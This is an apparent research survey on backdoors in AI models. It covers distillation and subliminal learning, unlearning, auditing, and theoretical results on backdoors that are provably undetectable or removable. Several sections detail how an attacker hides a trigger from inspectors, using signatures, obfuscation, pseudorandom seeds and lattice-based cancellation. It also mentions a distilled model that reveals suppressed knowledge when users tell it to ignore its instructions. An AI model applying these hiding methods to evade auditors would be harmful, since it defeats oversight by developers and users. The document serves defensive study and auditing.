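When the trigger was at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well from 150 examples as from a backdoored teacher, so replacing the teacher would not have protected them from an attacker who controlled both prompts and answers. The Qwen student, the smallest of the three, needed the backdoored teacher to learn the backdoor. The Llama and Gemma students also needed it when the trigger's position varied.

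Much of the teacher's help came from its text. Qwen students trained on the teacher's answers, without its probabilities, reached a selectivity of 0.398 with the trigger at the end and refused 62% of triggered prompts. Their training data contained the same refusals as the data used without a teacher, so the difference must come from the 2,850 harmless answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small model can imitate another model's style more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn the unusual examples, but they have not tested this.

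This result also makes the 1.5% in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment less reassuring for developers. Text transmits a backdoor well if the prompts contain the trigger, because the teacher then writes out the planted behaviour for the student to copy. For Qwen students, 60 such prompts had almost no effect, but 150 produced a strong backdoor.

When the data contained no triggered prompts, selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero for every model. That is encouraging, but Sumit and colleagues counted only refusals that began with the planted sentence, and a more lenient judge might have found some transfer. A similar measure missed all of the transfer in Mansurov and colleagues' students.

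The student's training data also determined where in a prompt the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end still refused 44% to 89% of prompts with the trigger in the middle. Their students refused 10% to 14% of prompts with the trigger in the middle, but 85% to 88% of prompts with it at the end. An auditor who tested the trigger only in the middle would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was nearly gone.

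### Subliminal learning

Checking the data for suspicious content would not have helped with the number sequences that improved a student's science score. Cloud and colleagues discovered this kind of transfer in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any answer that contains anything but numbers. A student trained on the remaining lists often names the same animal as its favourite. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat this experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

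Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not between models trained from different random starting weights. A simplified calculation shows why a shared start could matter. Take a network with weights w that outputs w·x, and a teacher with weights w + d, where d is the change that gave it the trait. A student that starts at w and trains on input x differs from the teacher's output by d·x, so a training step of size η changes its weights by η(d·x)x. The part of this change that points along d is proportional to

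d · [η(d·x)x] = η(d·x)²

which is never negative. Training on any input therefore moves the student towards the teacher's trait or leaves it where it was, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait.

For example, let d = (0, 1), so the trait depends only on the second weight, and suppose the training inputs are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The second weight has little effect on either output. Yet only the teacher's exact weights match its outputs on both inputs, so enough training reproduces the trait in full. In a deep network the argument is only approximate, and it requires the teacher and student to start with the same weights. If they don't, the number lists may depend on quite different parts of the two networks.

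According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues later traced the trait's transfer to a few "divergence tokens", which occur at positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving these out of the training loss mostly removes the transfer.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to the model's activations. Training on the teacher's number lists gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait reached the student. When they reset the student's activations along its own vector to their original values, more than half of the trait disappeared. The same vector affects number lists differently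 in another model, which would explain why the trait usually fails to transfer to one.

Nief and colleagues found that the transfer depends on the training method and the system prompt. Their students learned through LoRA, which trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights fixed. The transfer was strongest with medium-sized adapters and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. One student gave answers containing "wolf" 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training and 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

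A newer study, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), contradicts part of this. It reports transfer in a small model, Pythia-160M, with all its weights being trained. It also reports transfer between models that started from different random weights, though this was usually much weaker. The table shows results for variants of Pythia-160M trained on number lists. A run counts as a clear transfer if the student favoured the animal more than every comparison student did.

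| What teacher and student share | Runs with clear transfer | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A different starting point therefore reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, since one student in the last row gained 61 points. The largest gains between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability, so they may be rarer in practice.

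Different starting weights offered less protection when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and students that shared a base model with their teacher had no consistent advantage. Some of this transfer was fairly direct, because a teacher that prefers bears gives bear-related words slightly more probability even in ordinary text, and the student learns to do the same. When they excluded animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply within the same model and almost vanished from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia. This suggests that transfer between different models happens mainly through the probabilities of related words.

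Training on the teacher's probabilities also transmits a trait with much less data. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations of subliminal learning usually require tens of thousands of examples. Using probabilities, Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the full effect from a few hundred texts, each used many times.

These experiments mostly involve harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal, which affects a model's answers more broadly than a backdoor does. They provide little evidence that number lists could transmit a rare trigger. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, number lists transmitted almost none of the backdoor when the students trained on text.

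### Distillation after unlearning

The best evidence that distillation can remove something from a model comes from research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose a dangerous ability. Most unlearning methods only suppress the ability, and a little further training restores it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether the suppressed ability stays in the weights or in the behaviour.

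Lee and colleagues trained one small language model on English and Korean and another, which they called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students behaved almost exactly like the oracle, on Korean text as well as English. But when all three models were then trained on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The researchers found the same pattern in models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

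The two students had nearly identical outputs but very different hidden abilities, so no ordinary test of behaviour could have distinguished them. The difference in abilities came from their starting weights, so a developer who trains the suspect model itself to imitate a clean one may leave the unwanted structure in place.

Nobody has a perfect oracle in practice, so Lee and colleagues next used teachers whose unwanted abilities they had suppressed with three standard unlearning methods. Distilling each teacher into a randomly initialized student made relearning much slower, in some cases almost as slow as for a model that had never seen the unwanted data. The result depended on how well the unlearning had worked. One method left the arithmetic teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, and its student resisted relearning less than the student of a teacher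 that scored 80% and 1.3%.

Training from random weights requires a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and then repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. A larger α made the ability harder to relearn but made the repair take longer. At its strongest, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation.

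The results were less impressive on a realistic task. Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Gemma-2-2B. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly, but it lost nearly five points on MMLU, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the damaged model on too little data to repair it properly.

The teacher has to lose an unwanted behaviour before distillation, at least when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In a preliminary experiment described in the forum discussion *distillation robustifies unlearning*, a student distilled from an unchanged teacher still did well on a subject that had been deleted from the distillation data. The deleted data was probably similar enough to the remaining data that the teacher's predictions on the remaining data revealed the deleted subject.

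*DUET* (2026) also distils a teacher with a suppressed behaviour, but uses a prompt to suppress it. The models were tested on 500 questions about Harry Potter, with lower scores meaning that they revealed less. The prompted teacher scored 4.5, but 37.6 when users told it to ignore its instructions. The student scored 6.0 and 7.3 in the same two conditions. The suppression therefore no longer depends on a prompt that users can override, but the student may still retain the knowledge. The test involved no further training, which is how Lee and colleagues exposed what their bilingual student had retained.

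### Distilling to remove a mechanism

If a developer knows which ability to remove, the best-supported method is to suppress it in the teacher and then distil the teacher into a student with random weights. The student can be trained on the teacher's probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did throughout, because those probabilities no longer show the unwanted ability.

A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger can't suppress it before distilling the model. In that case, it is safer to train the student on the teacher's text than on its output probabilities. The prompts should come from a source that the teacher's supplier could not have influenced, and the student should start from a trusted model unrelated to the teacher. These choices reduce performance somewhat, since a student learns more per example from probabilities. They also don't guarantee that the backdoor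 is removed, and the next section considers when any method could.

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes distilling the abilities a model gained through reinforcement learning back into its base model, using examples chosen to avoid transferring bad tendencies. The base model is an attractive student because it probably has no coherent harmful goals. But the teacher was trained from that same base model, and subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights. A developer who follows the proposal should test the student for the unwanted tendencies, even if the chosen examples look harmless.

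### Comparing teacher and student

Sumit and colleagues recommend testing the teacher and student on the same inputs, some with the trigger, some with control strings and some with neither, and trying the trigger in several positions. They also recommend training a student on the same data without the teacher. If that student also acquires the backdoor, the developer has to clean the data, because replacing the teacher would not help. The auditor should also test the student's starting model, because otherwise they cannot tell whether an odd behaviour came from distillation or was already there.

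A judge that recognizes paraphrases should score the answers, and the auditor should check a sample by hand. The tests should use the student's deployment system prompt and then others, because a trait may be visible under only one of them. They should also cover behaviours related to the suspected one. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes acquire a trait similar but not identical to the teacher's, which a narrow test could miss. If the distillation data is no longer available, the weights may still help. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* presents a way to identify acquired traits from a student's LoRA adapter and the base model alone.

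If distillation was meant to remove an ability, the auditor should briefly train a copy of the student on that ability and compare its progress with that of a model that never had it. If the copy learns much faster, the ability was still in the student's weights.

Safeguards need retesting after distillation, as they do after other rewrites, even if the teacher is clean. In De Muri and colleagues' experiments, students distilled from a clean teacher answered about 10% of harmful requests when trained on most datasets, but about 20% when trained on mathematics problems.

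## What theory says can be hidden and what can be removed unseen

Every detector and cleaning method in the previous sections misses some backdoors. Better tools might catch more, but cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape every inspector with realistic computing power, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear. Other proofs show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it.

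### A rewrite that hides how a program works

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. The best-studied formal version is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It applies to Boolean circuits, which compute with AND, OR and NOT gates. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, give its two requirements:

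- The obfuscated circuit gives the same output as the original on every input.
- If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated circuit came from.

An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ, a number that sets the level of security. Random guessing between two circuits is right half the time, and an efficient algorithm may do better only by a negligible amount. An amount is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of λ, as 2^−λ does.

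The first requirement makes iO an exact rewrite, so it can't add or remove a backdoor. The second lets it hide any internal detail that differs between circuits with the same function. An efficient canonical form for circuits would meet both requirements, since equivalent circuits would become identical. It would also give a quick way to check whether any two circuits are equivalent. That problem is coNP-complete, so few researchers expect such a form to exist.

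In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build an efficient obfuscator if several well-studied problems are hard. "Efficient" here describes how the required computation grows, and the actual amount is still enormous. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa describe constructions that use indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as far from practical in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

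Kalavasis and colleagues extend iO to neural networks by converting the network into a circuit, obfuscating the circuit and converting the result back into a network. The first conversion keeps only k binary digits of each input. If the network's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, this step alters the output by at most L/2ᵏ. With L = 100 and k = 20, that is about 0.0001. Converting back adds another small error, so the obfuscated network is only ε-equivalent to the original.

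### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir defined undetectable backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Kalavasis and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest consultancy. The consultancy can use a secret key to adjust any application slightly, perhaps by changing a few digits of the salary, so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from one that an honest consultancy would have trained.

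The 2022 paper proved that an attacker can add such a backdoor to any model if the inspector has only black-box access. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only someone with the secret key can produce. The backdoored model checks whether its input contains a valid signature and, if so, changes its answer. An inspector who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning someone who has seen many doctored applications still can't make a new one.

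White-box access makes hiding much harder for the attacker, because the part of the network that checks signatures might be visible in the weights. For this setting, the 2022 paper proved undetectability only for two simple types of network with one hidden layer. The attacker changes only the random numbers that set the initial weights, then trains the network honestly. If a certain problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered numbers from random ones.

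According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the 2022 paper on these white-box constructions didn't compare what the key holder can do with what anyone else can do. In one of the two constructions, they say, an outsider can efficiently find better adversarial inputs than the key provides, so the key gives its holder no advantage.

### Hiding a backdoor with obfuscation

Kalavasis and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for networks of any architecture, but only if honest suppliers obfuscate their networks too. They argue that a supplier might do so to protect trade secrets or private training data. A dishonest supplier inserts the backdoor into the circuit just before obfuscation. The insertion changes the function on a tiny share of inputs, and the obfuscation, which is an exact rewrite, hides the change.

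The proof relies on a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches λ random digits into 2λ digits that look random to every efficient algorithm. The attacker picks a secret seed s and stores only the generator's output, r, in the circuit. The backdoor opens for inputs that contain a seed whose output is r, along with a valid signature. The argument then has three steps:

1. Replace r with 2λ truly random digits. No efficient algorithm can notice the difference.
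2. The generator has at most 2^λ possible outputs, out of 2^(2λ) strings of that length. A random string is therefore one of them with a chance of at most 2^−λ, which for λ = 128 is less than 1 in 10³⁸. Almost certainly, no seed opens the backdoor, and the circuit computes the same function as the clean one.
3. Because the two circuits now compute the same function, iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable.

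Each step makes a change that no efficient inspector can detect, so the inspector can't distinguish the backdoored network from the clean one either.

To hide the backdoor behind a hard problem, the attacker needs a way to produce random cases that are nearly all hard, and pseudorandom generators provide one. Choosing an NP-complete problem, such as finding an input that satisfies a complicated logical formula, isn't enough, because NP-completeness concerns only the worst case. If the attacker always used the same formula, an inspector might happen to have its solution.

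The theorem requires honest networks to be obfuscated, which is a serious limitation. Bogdanov and colleagues call such networks contrived, since each must contain a neural version of an obfuscated circuit. A buyer could also refuse obfuscated weights. The theorem's guarantee wouldn't cover an attacker whose network was the only obfuscated one on the market.

### The Alignment Research Center's game

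Since a defender can't always detect a backdoor from the weights alone, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* considers an easier task. The defender also receives one particular input and has to decide whether it triggers a backdoor. This would be enough for a monitor that checks each request as it arrives. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from a known class F. Every function in the class answers 0 or 1.
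2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, and it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the full description of the function and must say which case it is.

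The attacker must fix f before the trigger is chosen at random, because an attacker who knew the trigger in advance could make detection impossible for some classes of function. For example, if each function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, the attacker could choose an f that answers 1 on the trigger and an f* that answers 1 on another input chosen at random. This would in effect remove an existing backdoor instead of adding one. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with one randomly placed 1 and, almost always, an input where the answer is 0, so no defender could do better than guess.

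### How well an unlimited defender can do

The best confidence that a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(F), the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Functions of the form "answer 1 if x is above t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such function answers 1 on a smaller number and 0 on a larger one.

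The defence resembles distillation. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, predicts the answer on the given input from that sample alone, and repeats this with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor. With about 1/(5ε) inputs per sample, at least four samples in five should contain no input on which f and f* differ, so most predictions come from clean examples.

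The constants in the proof give a confidence of about 1 − 15 · VC(F) · ε. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of one in a million, that is 98.5%. With ε of one in 10,000, the formula guarantees nothing. Other methods face a limit too. Suppose a class can produce every pattern on 1,000 inputs, and D picks each input equally often. The attacker can reverse one answer, which changes the function on a thousandth of the distribution. The result is another pattern the class can produce, so nothing about it looks unusual.

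### Efficient defences and where they fail

The general defence takes exponential time, so it is impractical. But if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, a faster version of the same defence works for that class.

For some classes, defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives an answer at the end of each branch. When all inputs are equally likely, a branch with k questions handles a fraction 2^−k of them. Suppose f and f* are trees with at most 1,000 branches each, and ε is 2^−40. If the trigger passes through k questions in f and k* in f*, the two trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs, so k + k* must be at least 40. The chance that a random input reaches a branch of f with 20 or more questions is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The trigger must therefore nearly always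 reach a branch of more than 20 questions in f*, and the defender can reject any input that goes that deep.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* calls a method like this mechanistic, because it examines how the function reaches its answer. An exact rewrite can defeat a simple version of the idea. In the following formulas, writing two symbols together means AND, and ∨ means OR:

Original: x₄x₃

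Backdoored: x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃

Backdoored and rewritten: ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃

The last two are equivalent, and they differ from the original only when the first three variables are 1 and the fourth is 0. In a version with 30 variables, the added term x₁x₂…x₂₉ is true on about one random input in 537 million, so an inspector looking for rarely active parts would notice it. In the rewritten version, every gate receives each possible combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no part is rarely active, yet the backdoor is still there. A defender might do better by simplifying the formula first, but nobody has shown that this works for formulas in general.

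If iO and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, there is no efficient defence for circuits in general. The attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. After the trigger is chosen at random, the attacker "punctures" the key at that point. The punctured key gives the right output on every other input but reveals nothing about the output on the trigger. The attacker then stores the wrong output for the trigger separately and obfuscates the whole circuit.

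If the attacker had stored the right answer, the circuit would compute the original function, so iO would make it indistinguishable from the original. An efficient defender also can't detect a switch to the wrong answer, because it can't tell either answer from a coin toss. The defender therefore wins barely more than half the time.

A defender with unlimited computing power would nearly always win the same game. The circuits' VC dimension grows only polynomially with the number of input digits n, while ε is 2^−n, so their product is close to zero. The circuit's full description contains the information the defender needs, but extracting it takes too much computation.

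The theorem shows that no single efficient method can protect every circuit, but not that typical trained networks are hard to defend. Its authors think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically with input size.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing power can't detect

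The results so far assume that the inspector's computing power is limited. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor that even an unlimited inspector has almost no chance of detecting from the weights. It applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. It produces fewer numbers than it receives, and training never changes it.
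- In the remaining layers, small changes in the input can't cause very large changes in the output, and large changes can't cause very small ones. Ordinary ReLU units violate this condition. Leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, satisfy it.
- Inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values.

The backdoor gives the attacker a secret list z of +1s and −1s that they can add to any input x with almost no effect on the output. The attacker can therefore produce pairs of different inputs that get nearly identical outputs, which could be harmful in a system that decides whether two items match. The backdoor doesn't let the attacker choose what the network outputs.

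To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks z first and then samples a matrix whose product with z is nearly zero. For example, if z = (1, −1, 1) and a row of the matrix is (0.5, 1.2, 0.7), the row's product with z is 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.7 = 0, so adding z to an input doesn't change that row's result. The attacker does this for every row and trains the rest of the network normally.

This is hard to detect because ordinary random matrices also have such lists. When the first layer reduces n numbers to m, a random matrix almost certainly has some list of +1s and −1s that it shrinks to roughly 2^(−n/m) of the usual size. Finding one is very hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as much of modern cryptography assumes. The attacker's network therefore has no unusual part for an inspector to find, and the main difference is that the attacker knows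 one of the lists.

The attacker's method is slightly more likely to produce matrices with more of these lists. An inspector can use this to beat guessing by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With n = 1,000,000 inputs and m = 100 outputs from the first layer, √(m/n) is 0.01.

Bogdanov and colleagues tried their method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Their network turned each picture into a list of numbers that a simple classifier could sort into ten types with about 89% accuracy. A picture of an ankle boot and its altered version produced much closer lists than pictures of two different boots. The first layer reduced 784 numbers to 256, so √(m/n) is about 0.57. At that size, we can conclude almost nothing from the theorem about whether an inspector could detect the backdoor.

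In separate tests on single matrices with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted list gave results of around 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms reached 0.03 to 0.13. The backdoor was about a billion times stronger than anything the algorithms found. But to get this strength, the attacker has to choose a cancellation so extreme that the statistical guarantee no longer applies. Bogdanov and colleagues think these matrices may still be undetectable in practice but have not proved it.

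This backdoor depends on a very precise cancellation in the first layer, so later rounding that layer's weights to a few bits would probably ruin it, although the experiments did not test this. The maker of a network could also use the same construction legitimately, by revealing z to prove ownership.

### Removing errors without finding them

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can remove backdoors that are impossible to detect. It compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Its methods build on work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors.

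Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, which means that results wrap around at n as hours do on a clock. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the defender picks a random number u and computes

C(x + y) = P(P(x + u) + P(y − u))

With n = 100, x = 37, y = 45 and u = 80, the inner calls give 17 and 65, and the outer call gives 82, which is correct because the random number u cancels out.

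Each corrected answer uses three calls to P. If their errors are independent, all three calls are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, so the corrected answer is wrong at most about 39% of the time. A single corrected answer is less reliable than an average answer from P, but the defender can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the most common result. The error rate falls to about 1% with 101 repetitions and below one in a trillion with 1,001. This works even for sums that P always gets wrong, and the defender never learns which sums those are.

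An attacker would not scatter the errors at random. If P were wrong whenever the first number is 37, only 1% of inputs would be affected when n is 100, but every attempt to correct 37 + 45 would start with a faulty call. A secure method has to make each call look random regardless of the input. This is easy for a function that multiplies by a constant modulo n, because

f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u)

Whatever x is, u and x + u are each equally likely to be any number. If the attacker has corrupted 1% of inputs, each of the two calls has a 1% chance of hitting a corrupted input, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. This bound holds for every x, including the one the attacker cares about most.

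Randomized smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples, lacks this property. It averages a model's answers over inputs near the given one, and an attacker can corrupt the answers on all of those inputs without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy.

### Linear, polynomial and other simple functions

Most models take inputs from a limited range, so x + u may fall outside it. For functions that are close to linear, Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two random points on a straight line through the input, so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. The defender runs the suspect model on both points, extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to estimate the value at the input, and takes the median estimate over many repetitions.

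This magnifies small errors. Suppose the true values are 25 and 31 at distances 8 and 10 from the input, so the true value at the input is 1. If the model gives 31.1 instead of 31, the line gives 0.6 at the input, so an error of 0.1 becomes an error of 0.4. The magnification grows with the number of input dimensions n, because random points in a high-dimensional space tend to be far from any given input. But the method needs no labelled data, and the number of calls to the model doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples that grows in proportion to n.

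The same approach works for polynomials, but the error can grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ, where n is the number of input variables and d is the degree. With 100 variables and degree 3, this is 900³, or 729 million. The corrected answers would be useful only if the suspect model were extremely precise on most inputs.

Another method produces a complete clean model for functions whose inputs are all +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the inputs. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random and every parity in the true function has a weight of at least τ. A model with mean squared error of at most τ²/36 must then give noticeable weight to all the same parities. The defender queries the suspect model to find these parities and estimates their weights from trustworthy labelled data. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of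 parities, so the attacker's other choices don't affect the result. Functions that suit this method include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs.

### Canonicalization as a security goal

All these methods aim at what Goldwasser and colleagues call canonicalization. For each task, the defender specifies a distribution of clean models that doesn't depend on the suspect model. A method is secure if, for every suspect model that is accurate enough, the method's output is almost indistinguishable from a random draw from that distribution. The attacker's choice among accurate models then has almost no detectable effect on the output.

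Canonicalization in this sense replaces the function, whereas a canonical form of the weights keeps the function and any backdoor in it. The new model is accurate on average, but it can be wrong on an input that the suspect model got right, including one that a safeguard used to handle.

The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate, which the defender can check with a random sample of correctly labelled data. It also requires the true labels to belong to a suitable family, such as nearly linear functions. The defender often can't verify this and has to assume it. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker built the model, so obfuscating the model gives the attacker no protection.

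ARC's game makes almost the opposite assumptions:

| | ARC's game | Removal without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the data | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input in question | Chance | The attacker |
| What the defender has | The full description of the function | Black-box access and, for some methods, correctly labelled data |
| What the defender has to do | Decide whether this input triggers a backdoor | Give an accurate answer that the attacker can't influence |

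### Why no method works for every kind of data

A defender with enough labelled data can always discard the suspect model and train a new one. Removing a backdoor is worthwhile only if it is easier than retraining, and for data in general it can't be. The argument starts with a suspect model that always gives the true label. Removing a backdoor from it amounts to learning the true function while being able to look up its value on any input. Feldman proved in 2009 that such lookups give almost no advantage over random examples if the method has to work for every distribution of data.

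The proof assumes a learner that can ask questions and works for every distribution. Someone without access to the model can draw a large random sample of labeled data and run the learner as if the sample were all the data. They know every label in the sample, so they can answer all the learner's questions. The learner's result also holds approximately for the full data, because a large random sample resembles the population it came from.

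In the extreme case where the true labels are coin tosses, asking about one input reveals nothing about any other. A learner with random examples then needs only about twice as many as the total number of examples and questions the defender uses.

Both arguments concern black-box methods. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether access to the weights could make removal more efficient. Nor do the arguments rule out more efficient removal for particular kinds of data. For example, cryptographers widely believe that learning parities with noisy labels is infeasible from random examples, but it is easy when the learner can choose which inputs to have labeled.

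### How far the theorems reach toward language models

None of these results shows that someone has hidden an undetectable backdoor in a working language model, or that anyone could remove one. Kalavasis and colleagues come closest to hiding one. A language model reads discrete tokens, so converting it to a circuit is simpler than for an image network, but the attacker has to hide the key in the wording of the prompt instead of the last digits of a number. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that some method of doing this exists. They suggest, for example, using correct spellings for 0 and common typing errors for 1. At one digit per word, a 128-digit key would need 128 suitable words. Their version for language models also leaves out the signatures, so anyone who learned the key could reuse it. The obfuscation still requires far too much computation for a model of useful size.

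Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor doesn't carry over to language models, because their first layer is trained and their later layers don't meet the required condition. Even ordinary image classifiers usually fail that condition, because they compress their results into a few categories at the end. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two other papers from 2026, by Choudhary and colleagues and by Eggen and colleagues, that target more realistic image classifiers. These two papers' claims of undetectability are weaker, because they rest on experiments or on limits to the inspector's computing power.

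ARC's positive result also offers little help at this scale. If a class of networks had a VC dimension of 10 billion, the formula would guarantee 85% confidence only for backdoors that affect at most one input in a trillion. The theorem covers only functions that output 0 or 1, so it doesn't apply to backdoors that work by slightly shifting a model's probabilities, like those De Muri and colleagues designed.

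Removal without detection would be the most useful result to extend, because it would work however well the attacker had hidden the backdoor. But nobody has identified a suitable family of functions that includes answering questions or writing code. A defender could reword a prompt in several random ways and compare the answers, but this is closer to randomized smoothing than to the secure methods. Rewording preserves the prompt's meaning, which an attacker could use as the trigger.
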